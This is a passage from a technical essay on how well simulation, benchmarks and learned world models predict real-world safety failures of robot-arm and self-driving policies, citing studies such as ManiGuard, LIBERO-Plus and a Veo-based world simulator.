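In the more general version, the cost of a rollout can be any number, and α limits how far the cumulative distribution of simulated costs can rise above that of real costs. When the only outcomes are success and failure, α limits the difference between the simulated and real failure probabilities.

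A simulator with an α of 0.02 would be extremely good, since Hickok's was off by at least 9 percentage points for every policy. With 300,000 simulated rollouts and no failures, the bound is 0.00001 + 0.02 = 0.02001, about 2,000 times the target of 1 in 100,000. A billion more rollouts would barely lower the bound, because they shrink only the first term. To support the target, α has to be smaller than 0.00001. With an α of 0.000005, 600,000 rollouts without a failure would be enough.

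The mathematics is sound. Vincent and colleagues deliberately gave a simulated four-legged robot the wrong amount of randomness in its starting position, and the bound held at its stated confidence level whenever the resulting shift was within α. But α is hard to know, and they concede that specifying it may be challenging.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames try to measure the gap between simulation and reality directly in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They give the robot and a simple model the same command, compare where each ends up a moment later, repeat this *N* times from random starting points and keep the largest discrepancy. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new sample will exceed that discrepancy with a probability of at most ε. This worked well at modest probabilities. They checked controllers against the model with the measured discrepancy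 added as noise, and those controllers then steered small wheeled robots and a quadruped without further tuning.

The rule of three still limits this method for rare failures. Setting ε to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 samples, this time on hardware. Each sample on the quadruped lasts a tenth of a second, so collecting them would take about eight hours. That guarantee covers only single steps, though, and a one-minute rollout has 600 of them. If testers simply add up the risks of the steps, they must make ε 600 times smaller to keep the chance of a larger discrepancy anywhere in the rollout below 1 in 100,000. They would then need 180 million samples, or 5,000 hours, the same time it would take to run 300,000 one-minute rollouts on the real robot.

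An additive gap may be too pessimistic when the simulator contains the right hazard and gets its details slightly wrong. It is then plausible to assume that the real failure rate is at most a fixed multiple of the simulated one. If that multiple were two, 600,000 clean simulated rollouts would support the target. The assumption fails when the hazard is missing. If the simulated rate is zero because the simulator has no children in it, multiplying it cannot give the real rate. Akella and colleagues note that models often fail to capture a system's rarer behaviour, which is where the assumption would have to hold.

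The error can also differ between policies in the same simulator. *VLPSA* (2026), which tests a filter that steers a policy's arm movements away from obstacles, checked whether recorded collisions were genuine or artifacts of the physics engine. It judged 89% of them genuine without the filter, but only 41% with it. Raw collision counts would therefore have been about 2.4 times the genuine number for the filtered policy, compared with 1.1 times for the unfiltered one. How testers count contact can matter even more. In *Successful but Unsafe*, 41.7% of one agent's successes involved a collision according to the physics engine's flag, but only 6.4% did under another measure.

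### ManiGuard's safety rules

Few studies compare violation rates, and not just success rates, between simulation and hardware. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, did so as part of a larger benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm. It has 200 tasks in six families:

- **Clutter:** take an object from among crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything, or carry a full container without spilling.
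- **Cabinet:** put an object in a drawer without harming it or the obstacle in the way.
- **Stack:** take an object from a stack without toppling or dropping anything.
- **Lid:** put the lid on a container before moving it.
- **Jar:** close a jar before lifting it.
- **Dusty:** wipe a container and pour food into it without touching or dropping the food.

Each task has a safety rule, separate from its goal, written in a formal language for statements about time. Most rules require a condition to hold at all times, such as "the cup is upright". Others require one condition to hold until another does, such as "the jar stays on the table until it is closed". Software turns each rule into a small state machine that reads the simulation's exact state at every step. If the policy breaks the rule, the machine moves permanently into a "violated" state, but the rollout continues, so the policy can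 still complete the task and get credit for it.

Peng and colleagues ran each task in its original form and in four altered ones, which changed the colour of the main object, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the room. Every policy attempted each of the resulting 1,000 scenarios three times. The researchers tested three VLAs in their released form and four that they had fine-tuned on 40 safe, successful demonstrations per task, with a separate version for each family.

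The fine-tuned policies broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of their successful rollouts. Two of them, π0 and π0.5, succeeded almost equally often (32.0% and 31.8% of rollouts), so their success rates could not have predicted that π0 would commit violations in 23.8% of rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5%.

The models without fine-tuning seemed fairly safe, with no violation in 78–83% of rollouts, largely because they often touched nothing. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors, the chance that the policy touches a relevant object and the chance of a violation once it has. For π0, fine-tuning lowered the chance of a violation after contact from 29.6% to 24.8%, but it raised the chance of contact from 56.3% to 95.8%, so the overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%.

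Policies succeeded safely less often in the altered scenes, and different policies were vulnerable to different changes. A new room cut π0.5's rate of safe success from 29.8% to 21.8%. Rewording the instruction cut that of SmolVLA, a smaller model, from 7.5% to 0.5%. The raw violation rate can hide this kind of decline. When the objects in the Jar tasks moved, π0.5's violations fell slightly, from 30 to 27 of 78 rollouts. But it touched the objects in only 40 rollouts, compared with 77 before, so its violation rate in the rollouts where it touched them rose from 39% to about 67%.

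Increasing the number of demonstrations per task from 8 to 40 raised π0.5's safe success in the Clutter family from 64% to 80%. In the Cabinet family, safe success stayed below 4% throughout, and the violation rate per attempt moved between 30% and 42% with no steady trend. Peng and colleagues suspect that tasks like those in Cabinet need different demonstrations, such as near-failures and recoveries, not just more of the same kind. Stating the safety rule in the instruction made attempts at the Jar tasks safer for all three policies they tried, but gave no consistent benefit in Stack.

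### From the simulated arm to the real one

For the hardware comparison, Peng and colleagues tested the three strongest fine-tuned policies on two tasks, one from Clutter and a shortened one from Cabinet that ended once the drawer was open. They ran each policy on each task in the original scene and with changes. In half of the changed rollouts they recoloured the main object, and in the other half they moved the objects. They ran each of the 12 combinations of policy, task and scene 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real arm.

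Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success. The three policies always ranked in the same order by safe success in simulation and reality. But the correlation for the violation rate was 0.09. The table gives the number of violations in 30 simulated rollouts, then in 30 real ones.

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
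|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, original | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

In Clutter, the simulator produced no violations in 180 rollouts, while the real arm produced 57. In the changed scene, π0.5 completed the task in 27 of 30 real rollouts, but 14 of those 27 successes were unsafe. It completed the task in only 18 of 30 simulated rollouts, so success rates alone would misleadingly suggest that the simulator was too pessimistic.

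A longer simulated test would not have revealed the problem either. The same three policies had no violations in 2,475 simulated rollouts across the full set of Clutter tasks. By the rule of three, their average violation rate in simulation was below about 0.12%, compared with 32% on the real arm, though the real rate comes from a single scene.

In Cabinet, the simulator produced violations but wrongly predicted how changing the scene would affect them. When the scene changed, violations fell from 27 to 19 of 90 rollouts in simulation but rose from 29 to 37 on the real arm. In the changed scene, the simulator also ranked the three policies in the reverse of their real order.

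### How much weight the 0.09 can bear

Thirty rollouts is a small sample, and small samples push correlations towards zero. If the true violation rate is 10%, the standard error on 30 rollouts is √(0.1 × 0.9/30), or about 5.5 percentage points. If all 12 true rates had been close to 10%, the noise would have been larger than the differences between them, and an *r* near zero would have been uninformative.

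But the rates varied much more than that, from 0% to 40% in simulation and from 0% to 70% on the real arm. The standard correction for sampling noise raises the correlation only from 0.09 to about 0.10. Clutter doesn't fully explain the low correlation either, since the six Cabinet combinations alone have an *r* of 0.02.

A more serious weakness is that the data cover only 12 combinations. If we treat these as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.5 to 0.6 for the violation rate and about 0.70 to 0.97 for success. The data are good evidence that violations transferred less well than success, but a moderate correlation for violations is still possible.

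The simulator may be only part of the problem. Peng and colleagues matched the physical scenes roughly, used one scene per task, and call the work an initial study. Rough matching can't be the whole explanation, because the same rollouts in the same scenes gave a correlation of 0.91 for success, but it may matter more for safety. Moving a cup by two centimetres rarely stops an arm from grasping its target, but it can easily affect whether the elbow hits the cup.

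Differences in scoring are another possible cause. In simulation, software counted a Clutter object as toppled only if it tilted more than 45 degrees, while on the real arm a human operator decided whether an object had toppled. If the operator was stricter about wobbling cups, that could explain some of the 57 violations, though only a very strict standard would explain them all. Having the operator also score videos of the simulated rollouts would have helped to settle this.

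### Finding a failure without counting it

Defenders of simulation can reply that these requirements are too strict. A developer who sees a simulated arm knock over a vase knows that this can happen, and can fix it without knowing whether it happens once in a thousand rollouts or once in a million. On this view, a simulator only has to reveal each type of failure, and real trials can measure how often each type occurs.

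A failure can be extremely rare overall but common under particular conditions. If an arm knocks over a vase in 30% of rollouts when the vase is in one spot, ten real trials with the vase there have a 97% chance of reproducing the fault at least once. Confirming a failure that simulation has already found therefore takes few real trials, even when it would take years to turn up by chance.

ManiGuard's Cabinet task partly supports the reply. Peng and colleagues show GR00T N1.6 knocking the object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm, so a developer could have found this fault in simulation alone. But they illustrate only this one behaviour and don't report how many of the other types of violation matched between simulation and the real arm. The Clutter task counts against the reply because the simulator never produced a violation of any type, so a developer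 would have had nothing to reproduce or fix.

Hickok is a broader comparison, though of task failures rather than safety violations. It compared two versions of one model on 906 matched pairs of rollouts, one trained and tested on the real arm and the other trained and tested in simulation. For tasks that involved positioning an object, Hickok sorted the failures into three types: choosing the wrong object, failing to grasp or release it, and putting it in the wrong place. The two versions had similar overall mixes of failure types, and about 13% of the failures in one would have had to change type to match the other. Individual pairs matched much less well. When both versions failed, they failed in the same way 47% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Some of the mismatch must come from the different training data and starting positions. Similar mixes may be enough for a developer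 deciding what to work on next.

Three broad types make for an easy test, however, and the failures that a simulator misses tend to depend on a physical detail that it models incorrectly. When Hickok ran the best of the five policies on the real arm, it failed to put objects in the bin seven times, and in five of those it knocked the bin. The simulated bin was heavier and harder to knock out of place. Weighing the real bin would therefore have been a better way to find the problem than even a very thorough search of that simulator, which could easily have missed it.

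## Distribution shift and the tail of the training data

Giving a simulated bin its true weight improves the test but doesn't change the policy. Many rare failures originate in the policy because its training data barely covered the conditions in which it fails. A policy can reach such conditions through its own small mistakes, even if the room hasn't changed.

### How small errors compound

Most VLAs learn largely by imitation. An expert, often a person steering the arm by remote control, performs a task many times, and developers train the policy to predict the expert's action from each observation. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Good experts seldom get into difficulty, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from it. If the arm reaches a centimetre too far and tips the can, the next image looks unlike anything in the demonstrations,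 and the policy becomes more likely to make another mistake.

Small per-step error rates matter because a rollout has many steps. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of making at least one error over 500 steps (33 seconds at 15 commands a second) is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

How much an error costs depends on whether the policy recovers. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the total cost that grows with the square of the task's length. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π over *T* steps. If ε is the chance that π departs from the action of the expert, π*, in the situations that the expert meets, then

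J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of the square. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the policy is completely lost from then on, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the average loss is about 107 steps per rollout, while a policy that recovered immediately from every error would lose half a step. Doubling the task to 1,000 steps raises the average loss to about 368. Tests on held-out demonstrations (recordings kept out of training) can measure ε, but they don't show whether the policy recovers.

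One remedy is to collect data in the situations the policy reaches. In DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), developers run the policy, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the developers retrain the policy on all the data so far. If a single wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is roughly *uTε*, with *ε* now measured in the situations the policy reaches. This is a large improvement when mistakes are easy to correct. But some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone, and in the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, so the extra cost can again grow with *T*².

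Robots may also face a worse problem than the original bound suggests, because they choose joint positions from a continuous range rather than actions from a short list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) presents tasks on which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error that grows exponentially with the number of steps, relative to its error on the demonstrations. This happens even though disturbances in these systems die away on their own. Common design choices can avoid this growth, such as committing to several actions at a time or using diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help.

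Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested recovery directly in *RoboRecover*. In simulation, they replayed the actions leading up to a mishap, such as a dropped or displaced object, and then handed control to a policy with the original instruction. On LIBERO, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.8% of rollouts from normal starting positions but only 48.0% from off-course ones. π0.5 succeeded slightly less often from normal positions (94.2%) but more often from off-course ones (64.4%).

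Li, Zhao and colleagues kept only situations from which four reference policies had recovered in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. This excluded trivial and nearly hopeless cases, so the recovery rates don't estimate how often a robot would recover in ordinary use. The comparison between policies is more useful, and shows that the best policy from a normal start may not be the best after a mistake.

### Learning the wrong cue

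A policy can also predict the expert's actions for the wrong reasons. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. Covering the dashboard makes the policy better. Researchers call this error causal confusion, a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in training but doesn't cause it.

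De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two driving policies, only one of which was given the car's recent path. That policy predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). But when the two policies drove, it had more collisions, 6.49 on average compared with 3.38, and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a developer who chose by the held-out score would have picked the worse driver. The likely reason is that drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so a policy can score well by copying the recent past.

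Policies for robot arms learn similar shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and of another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first, because it had learned to identify the task from the camera angle.

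They trace the problem to how researchers assemble large robot datasets. Open X-Embodiment, a popular collection, has over a million recordings, but it combines many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. A policy can therefore work out the likely task from the room. For two datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues measure the link between task and viewpoint as

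I = 4 / (C + 4)

where *C* adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of the tasks and viewpoints within each dataset. If each has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and *I* is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away completely. With 16 equally common tasks and 16 equally common viewpoints in each, *C* is 16 and *I* falls to 0.2. However, the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from, and so rules out half the tasks. To remove the shortcut altogether, the datasets have to share viewpoints and tasks.

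It is debatable whether causal confusion is a separate problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers deny that it is and blame the distribution shift that a policy's own actions cause. Either way, each known case has needed its own fix or expensive expert labelling, as in DAgger.

### Equal scores and different failures

In the video game, choosing by the held-out test gave the wrong policy. Often the test can't show which model is better, because many different models fit the ordinary data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return any of these models and nothing in it favors one that will work in deployment.

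Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. The 50 copies scored almost the same on the usual test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's score on the usual test and its score on any type of corrupted image. A copy's score on one type of corruption also didn't reliably predict its score on another.

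These were classifiers, not robots, but the rare cases in a robot's training data provide even less training signal. If clear glasses appear in 3 of 10,000 demonstrations, a policy that never learns to handle them can score almost as well on a held-out test with the same mix. Two copies of the policy could each score 95%, and one of them might smash every glass it touches. A few dozen trials with glasses would reveal the difference much faster than a larger test with the same mix. Retraining also creates a new copy, so a glass test passed before retraining is weak evidence about the new version.

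### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testing with glasses is possible only if somebody has thought of glasses. For conditions that nobody has listed, it is still possible to estimate how common they are as a group. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which his colleague I. J. Good later published, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once:

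P(next event is of an unseen type) ≈ N₁ / N

Here *N* is the number of events so far and *N₁* is the number of types seen once. Suppose a delivery robot logs 10,000 encounters on the pavement and sorts them by type. If 12 types, such as a loose horse or a wedding procession, occurred exactly once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. About 1,200 of the next million encounters would then belong to types missing from the log.

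This works because each encounter in the log can be compared with the other 9,999 as if it had come after them. Only the 12 one-off encounters are of a type that doesn't appear among the others, so each would have been new to a robot that had logged everything else. The share of one-off encounters in the log is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of future encounters that will be of a new type.

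The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that the events are independent draws from them. If the robot moves from a business district to a seaside town, the old figure no longer applies. Even in one place, events that cluster are not independent. For example, 40 people on stilts at a carnival would count as a common type, although the robot met them on only one occasion. Counting days or locations instead of individual encounters reduces this problem.

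The estimate also depends on how finely the events in the log are divided into types. With very broad types such as "person" and "vehicle", *N₁* could be zero, which would make the estimated chance of something new zero as well. The estimate covers only how often something new will turn up, not whether the robot will handle it badly, and most new events may be harmless.

Carmakers need arguments of this kind. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at a car company, who proposed 12 questions about testing. The two that tied for the highest rating both concerned end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving. The first was how this design changes testing, and the second was how to argue that testing is complete. The researchers found 16 relevant studies for the first question, all mainly about generating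 dangerous scenarios, and one for the second.

### VLAs under controlled shift

Recent benchmarks measure the effect of distribution shift by changing one thing at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for four of the models under five of the changes.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Object layout |
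|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 34.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 70.3% |

A policy's score on the original tasks poorly predicts its score under changed conditions. UniVLA and π0 differ by one point on the original tasks and by 44 points when the arm starts in a different pose. π0-FAST ranked eighth of the ten policies on the original tasks but first with changed cameras.

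A high score under shift can also be misleading. Rewording the instruction lowered success less than most other changes did, apparently because some policies hardly used the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and policies often still reached for the soup.

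Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, attribute such behaviour to memorised movements. LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved very slightly, so a policy can score over 90% by repeating movements from training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. When they moved the target object more than 0.2 simulator units, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely. π0.5 lasted until about 0.4 units.

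The size of the changes affects how alarming these results are. Fei and colleagues describe their changes as modest, but some put the camera twice as far away or moved it a long way around the scene, much further than a knock to the tripod would. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) grades each change by strength. The success rate of GR00T N1.7 was 63%, 46% and 29% at three increasing levels of camera shift, and 61%, 56% and 42.5% with increasing numbers of typing errors in the instruction. The grading is imperfect, though, as adding more distracting objects raised success from 72% to 81.5%.

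Newer policies are doing better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeded in 80.0% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without training on them, compared with 69.6% for the best policy in the 2025 study that had not trained on them either. ABot-M0 scored 96.8% on the original tasks, so those tasks would hide most of its remaining weakness. These benchmarks also weight variants without regard to how often a robot would encounter them, so they are good for finding weak points but can't provide a failure probability.

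### The tail of a long-tail driving dataset

Car developers try to cover the tail of the data by searching large driving logs for unusual events. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of driving time, finding 12 hours of them takes at least 40,000 hours of driving. Waymo scores a model by comparing the path the model proposes with paths that human raters have judged.

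This test allows for several good responses to a strange situation, which is better than measuring the distance from what the recorded driver did. But it is open-loop, meaning no car drives the proposed path, so it can't show whether small errors would compound on a road.

Even a dataset of rare events has a tail. *nuReasoning* (2026) has 20,000 driving clips that human experts confirmed as unusual, with difficulty scores from 5 to 10. About 81% score 5 or 6, which means the car has to respond, for example by slowing down or giving way, but isn't close to a collision. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, score 9 or 10. A model trained on this dataset would get plenty of practice with roadworks, which make up a large share of the clips, but very little with the hardest situations.

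### More data, rarer data or synthetic data

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study self-driving cars, argue that when coverage is thin, collecting more data of the same kind is a very inefficient way to improve safety. They call the problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are so infrequent that nearly all the data contains almost no information about them, and the little there is gets lost in noise.

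If a fraction *p* of *n* training examples is informative about a hazard, the relative random error in what a model learns about it is roughly 1/√(np). When 1 example in 10,000 is informative, a million examples contain 100 useful ones, which gives an error of about 10%. If 1 in 100 is informative, 10,000 examples give the same error. Random testing has the same weakness, and Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* that it gets worse as a system improves.

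A good model may not need to see every hazard in training. People brake for a runaway shopping trolley without having practised it, and ABot-M0's results suggest that policies are getting better at handling changes they weren't trained on. This supports larger and more varied training, but it doesn't show which rare conditions a particular policy will handle. Xing and colleagues' findings also count against simply adding recordings, and in ManiGuard, extra demonstrations raised safe success in one family of tasks but hardly changed it in another.

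Targeted data is more efficient when developers know what they are looking for. Li, Zhao and colleagues found training situations from which π0.5 rarely recovered but another policy usually did. They used the successful recoveries to train a correction that controlled the arm for 30 steps before returning control to π0.5. Recovery on separate test situations rose from 64.4% to 71.2%, or to 75.5% when a second model determined when to apply the correction. The gain is useful but modest, and about a quarter of the rollouts still failed even with the second model. For self-driving cars, such data is hard to collect on the road because staging near-crashes is too dangerous. If near-crashes make up half the training set, the car may also start braking for things that are almost never dangerous.

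Synthetic data avoids the danger and most of the cost. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful simulated demonstrations under varied conditions and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. These are its success rates on LIBERO-Plus.

| | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55.6% | 21.7% | 81.0% | 92.7% | 91.0% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
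| After | 92.8% | 30.3% | 85.8% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 89.3% | 77.6% |

The extra training nearly solved the camera problem but left the arm failing in about 70% of rollouts from unfamiliar starting poses. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 66.0% success on starting poses by changing how a policy represents its movements. The policy expresses each movement relative to a local frame inferred from its observations, rather than in coordinates fixed to the room. With changed cameras, however, it reached only 69.7%, compared with 92.8% from synthetic data. Some failures that seem to come from a shortage of data are therefore partly caused by the policy's design, and a developer should identify the cause before collecting another 20,000 demonstrations.

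Synthetic data also has gaps, because a generator varies only what its makers chose to vary or what its training data contained. Fei and colleagues varied cameras in both the synthetic data and the tests, which is the easiest case for the method. Developers still depend on real operation for the first example of a hazard that nobody has imagined.

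## Learned world models as test environments

A physics engine contains only the objects and hazards that somebody has modelled. A world model learns from video, so it might simulate a flooded street or a dog on the worktop without anybody building the scene. Several companies and laboratories now test robot policies in world models. Some of these models rank policies well, and one has exposed unsafe behaviour that a real robot then repeated. But many show robots succeeding with actions that should have failed, which is a dangerous error in a safety test.

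### A rollout inside a video model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) further trains Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. Given an image of a scene and a list of future robot poses, the resulting model predicts the images that follow. The robot has two arms and four cameras, and the model generates all four views together as tiles of one picture.

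A test starts with a real image from each camera and a written instruction. The policy outputs 50 commands for its next second of movement. The video model generates what the cameras would see during those movements, the policy reacts to the generated images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks it as a success or failure. The predicted success rate is the share of videos marked as successes.

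A video model doesn't calculate contact forces or exact positions, so testers must judge the result from images alone. They can't apply a check such as the 200-newton force limit in SafeVLA-Bench.

### Where errors enter

The robot arm in a world model's generated video may not follow the commands. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of feeding actions to the same video model. With the actions supplied as a side input, the model scored 0.162 for following the real arm's path, hardly better than the 0.158 it scored with no actions at all. Drawing the planned movements as images that line up with the video raised the score to 0.353.

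Contact is another weak point. The place where a gripper touches an object may cover only a few pixels, so an error there barely affects the model's training objective, but it can change what the policy does next. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that misses an object while the video shows the object rising with it. The policy sees what looks like a successful grasp and moves on to carrying.

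Errors also build up because each generated segment becomes the starting point for the next. Ma and colleagues measured pixel accuracy in decibels, where higher is better, over 40 seconds of generated video. The accuracy of SVD, an openly available model, fell from 14.1 dB in the first eight seconds to 6.9 dB in the last eight. Another open model, Wan 2.1, did much better once the researchers gave it a memory of the first frame and earlier movements, falling only from 19.8 dB to 17.4 dB.

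Finally, the judge that scores the videos can be wrong. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to imitate people's scores, which ran from 0 to 3 and covered both the outcome and the quality of the video. It gave the same score as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. Automatic measures without such training can fail to track people's scores. A general vision-language model's ratings of physical interaction had a correlation of −0.11 with people's scores across the world models. The correlation for background stability was even lower, at −0.45, since a completely still video has a perfectly stable background.

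### The Veo study

Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a VLA on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions were misspelled, reworded or translated. The video model ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but had a strong linear correlation with them. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including those in the tests below.

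The researchers then used an image-editing model to create unfamiliar scenes from the overhead photograph, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. A second version of Veo generated the other three camera views. To check the predictions, the researchers recreated the edited scenes with real objects and tested five versions of the policy.

For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most, followed by the cloth, and that the toys would have the least effect. The correlation between predicted and real success across the changes was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06, though four kinds of change are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead, so a developer would know to work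 on how well it follows instructions.

The same method can search for dangerous behaviour. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and used a language model to keep only those where safety depended on both the image and the request. They excluded requests whose wording alone shows they are dangerous, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without running the policy. In one scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the simulated gripper touched a human hand beside it. In another, the simulated robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

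These reproductions are good evidence that a world model can find real hazards. A false alarm does little harm, because a short trial with props exposes it. However, the researchers give only examples, and don't report how many predicted hazards failed to appear on hardware or how often the real robot misbehaved where the video looked safe. Measuring how often the model misses hazards would require real trials of scenes where it predicted none.

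The paper reports that the model struggles with contact involving small objects, and in one video an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Eight seconds is also too short for many household tasks.

### Events the fleet never saw

The world model Waymo announced in February 2026 is based on Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied set of videos, whereas most driving simulators learn only from road data collected by the company that builds them. Waymo argues that this broader training lets engineers explore situations its cars have never encountered. The demonstrations include one of a car escaping a fire and another of a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

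Engineers can also start from real events. They can replay a recorded drive with different steering or braking, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded, which Waymo considers the most realistic method because it begins with a real scene.

The claim is plausible as far as appearance goes. A model that has learned from wildlife films can probably draw an elephant on a road. But a safety test also depends on how the elephant reacts to the car, what the lidar would detect and how well the brakes work in water. Engineers can't check the simulation of events the fleet never encountered, because they have no recordings to compare it with. They could partly test the model by keeping every recording of a known event, such as snowfall, out of training and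 then comparing its simulation of that event with the recordings.

A world model makes it much easier to test a hazard such as an elephant, but an engineer still has to think of the hazard and request it. Generating a flood also doesn't ensure that a car handles one, and flooding led to a recall that the next section covers.

### Commanded failures that become successes

The Veo predictions were too pessimistic overall. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem, excessive optimism, in 12 configurations of other world models. The researchers kept the starting image from recordings of successful robot tasks but altered the actions so that the robot should fail. It might grip too weakly, let go too early, let the object slip while carrying it, make shaky contact, tilt its wrist or overshoot. For models that take text instead of motor commands, the researchers described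 the failure in words.

Optimism bias here means the probability that the generated video shows success when the actions should lead to failure. The failure-preservation score is 100% minus this bias. The table compares this score with how often the video shows the task completed under normal actions.

| World model | Task completed under normal actions | Failure preserved under altered actions |
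|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| Same model after more training on robot successes | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| Same model after more training on robot successes | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0% | 35.9% |
| Happy Horse | 96.0% | 56.4% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.0% | 87.2% |

Extra training on successes made the smaller DreamDojo far better at showing normal tasks but much worse at showing failures, where its score fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Making the model larger didn't improve the failure scores either. Nearly all of these scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 tests per model. With so few tests, differences of a few points mean little, but the smaller model's fall is large enough to take seriously.

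Wan 2.1 has the best failure score, but this probably reflects poor video quality rather than an ability to predict failure. In a pilot study by the same researchers, people judged only 6.9% of its videos physically plausible. Video this poor will rarely show a recognisable success, whatever the robot does.

### Testing on verified failures

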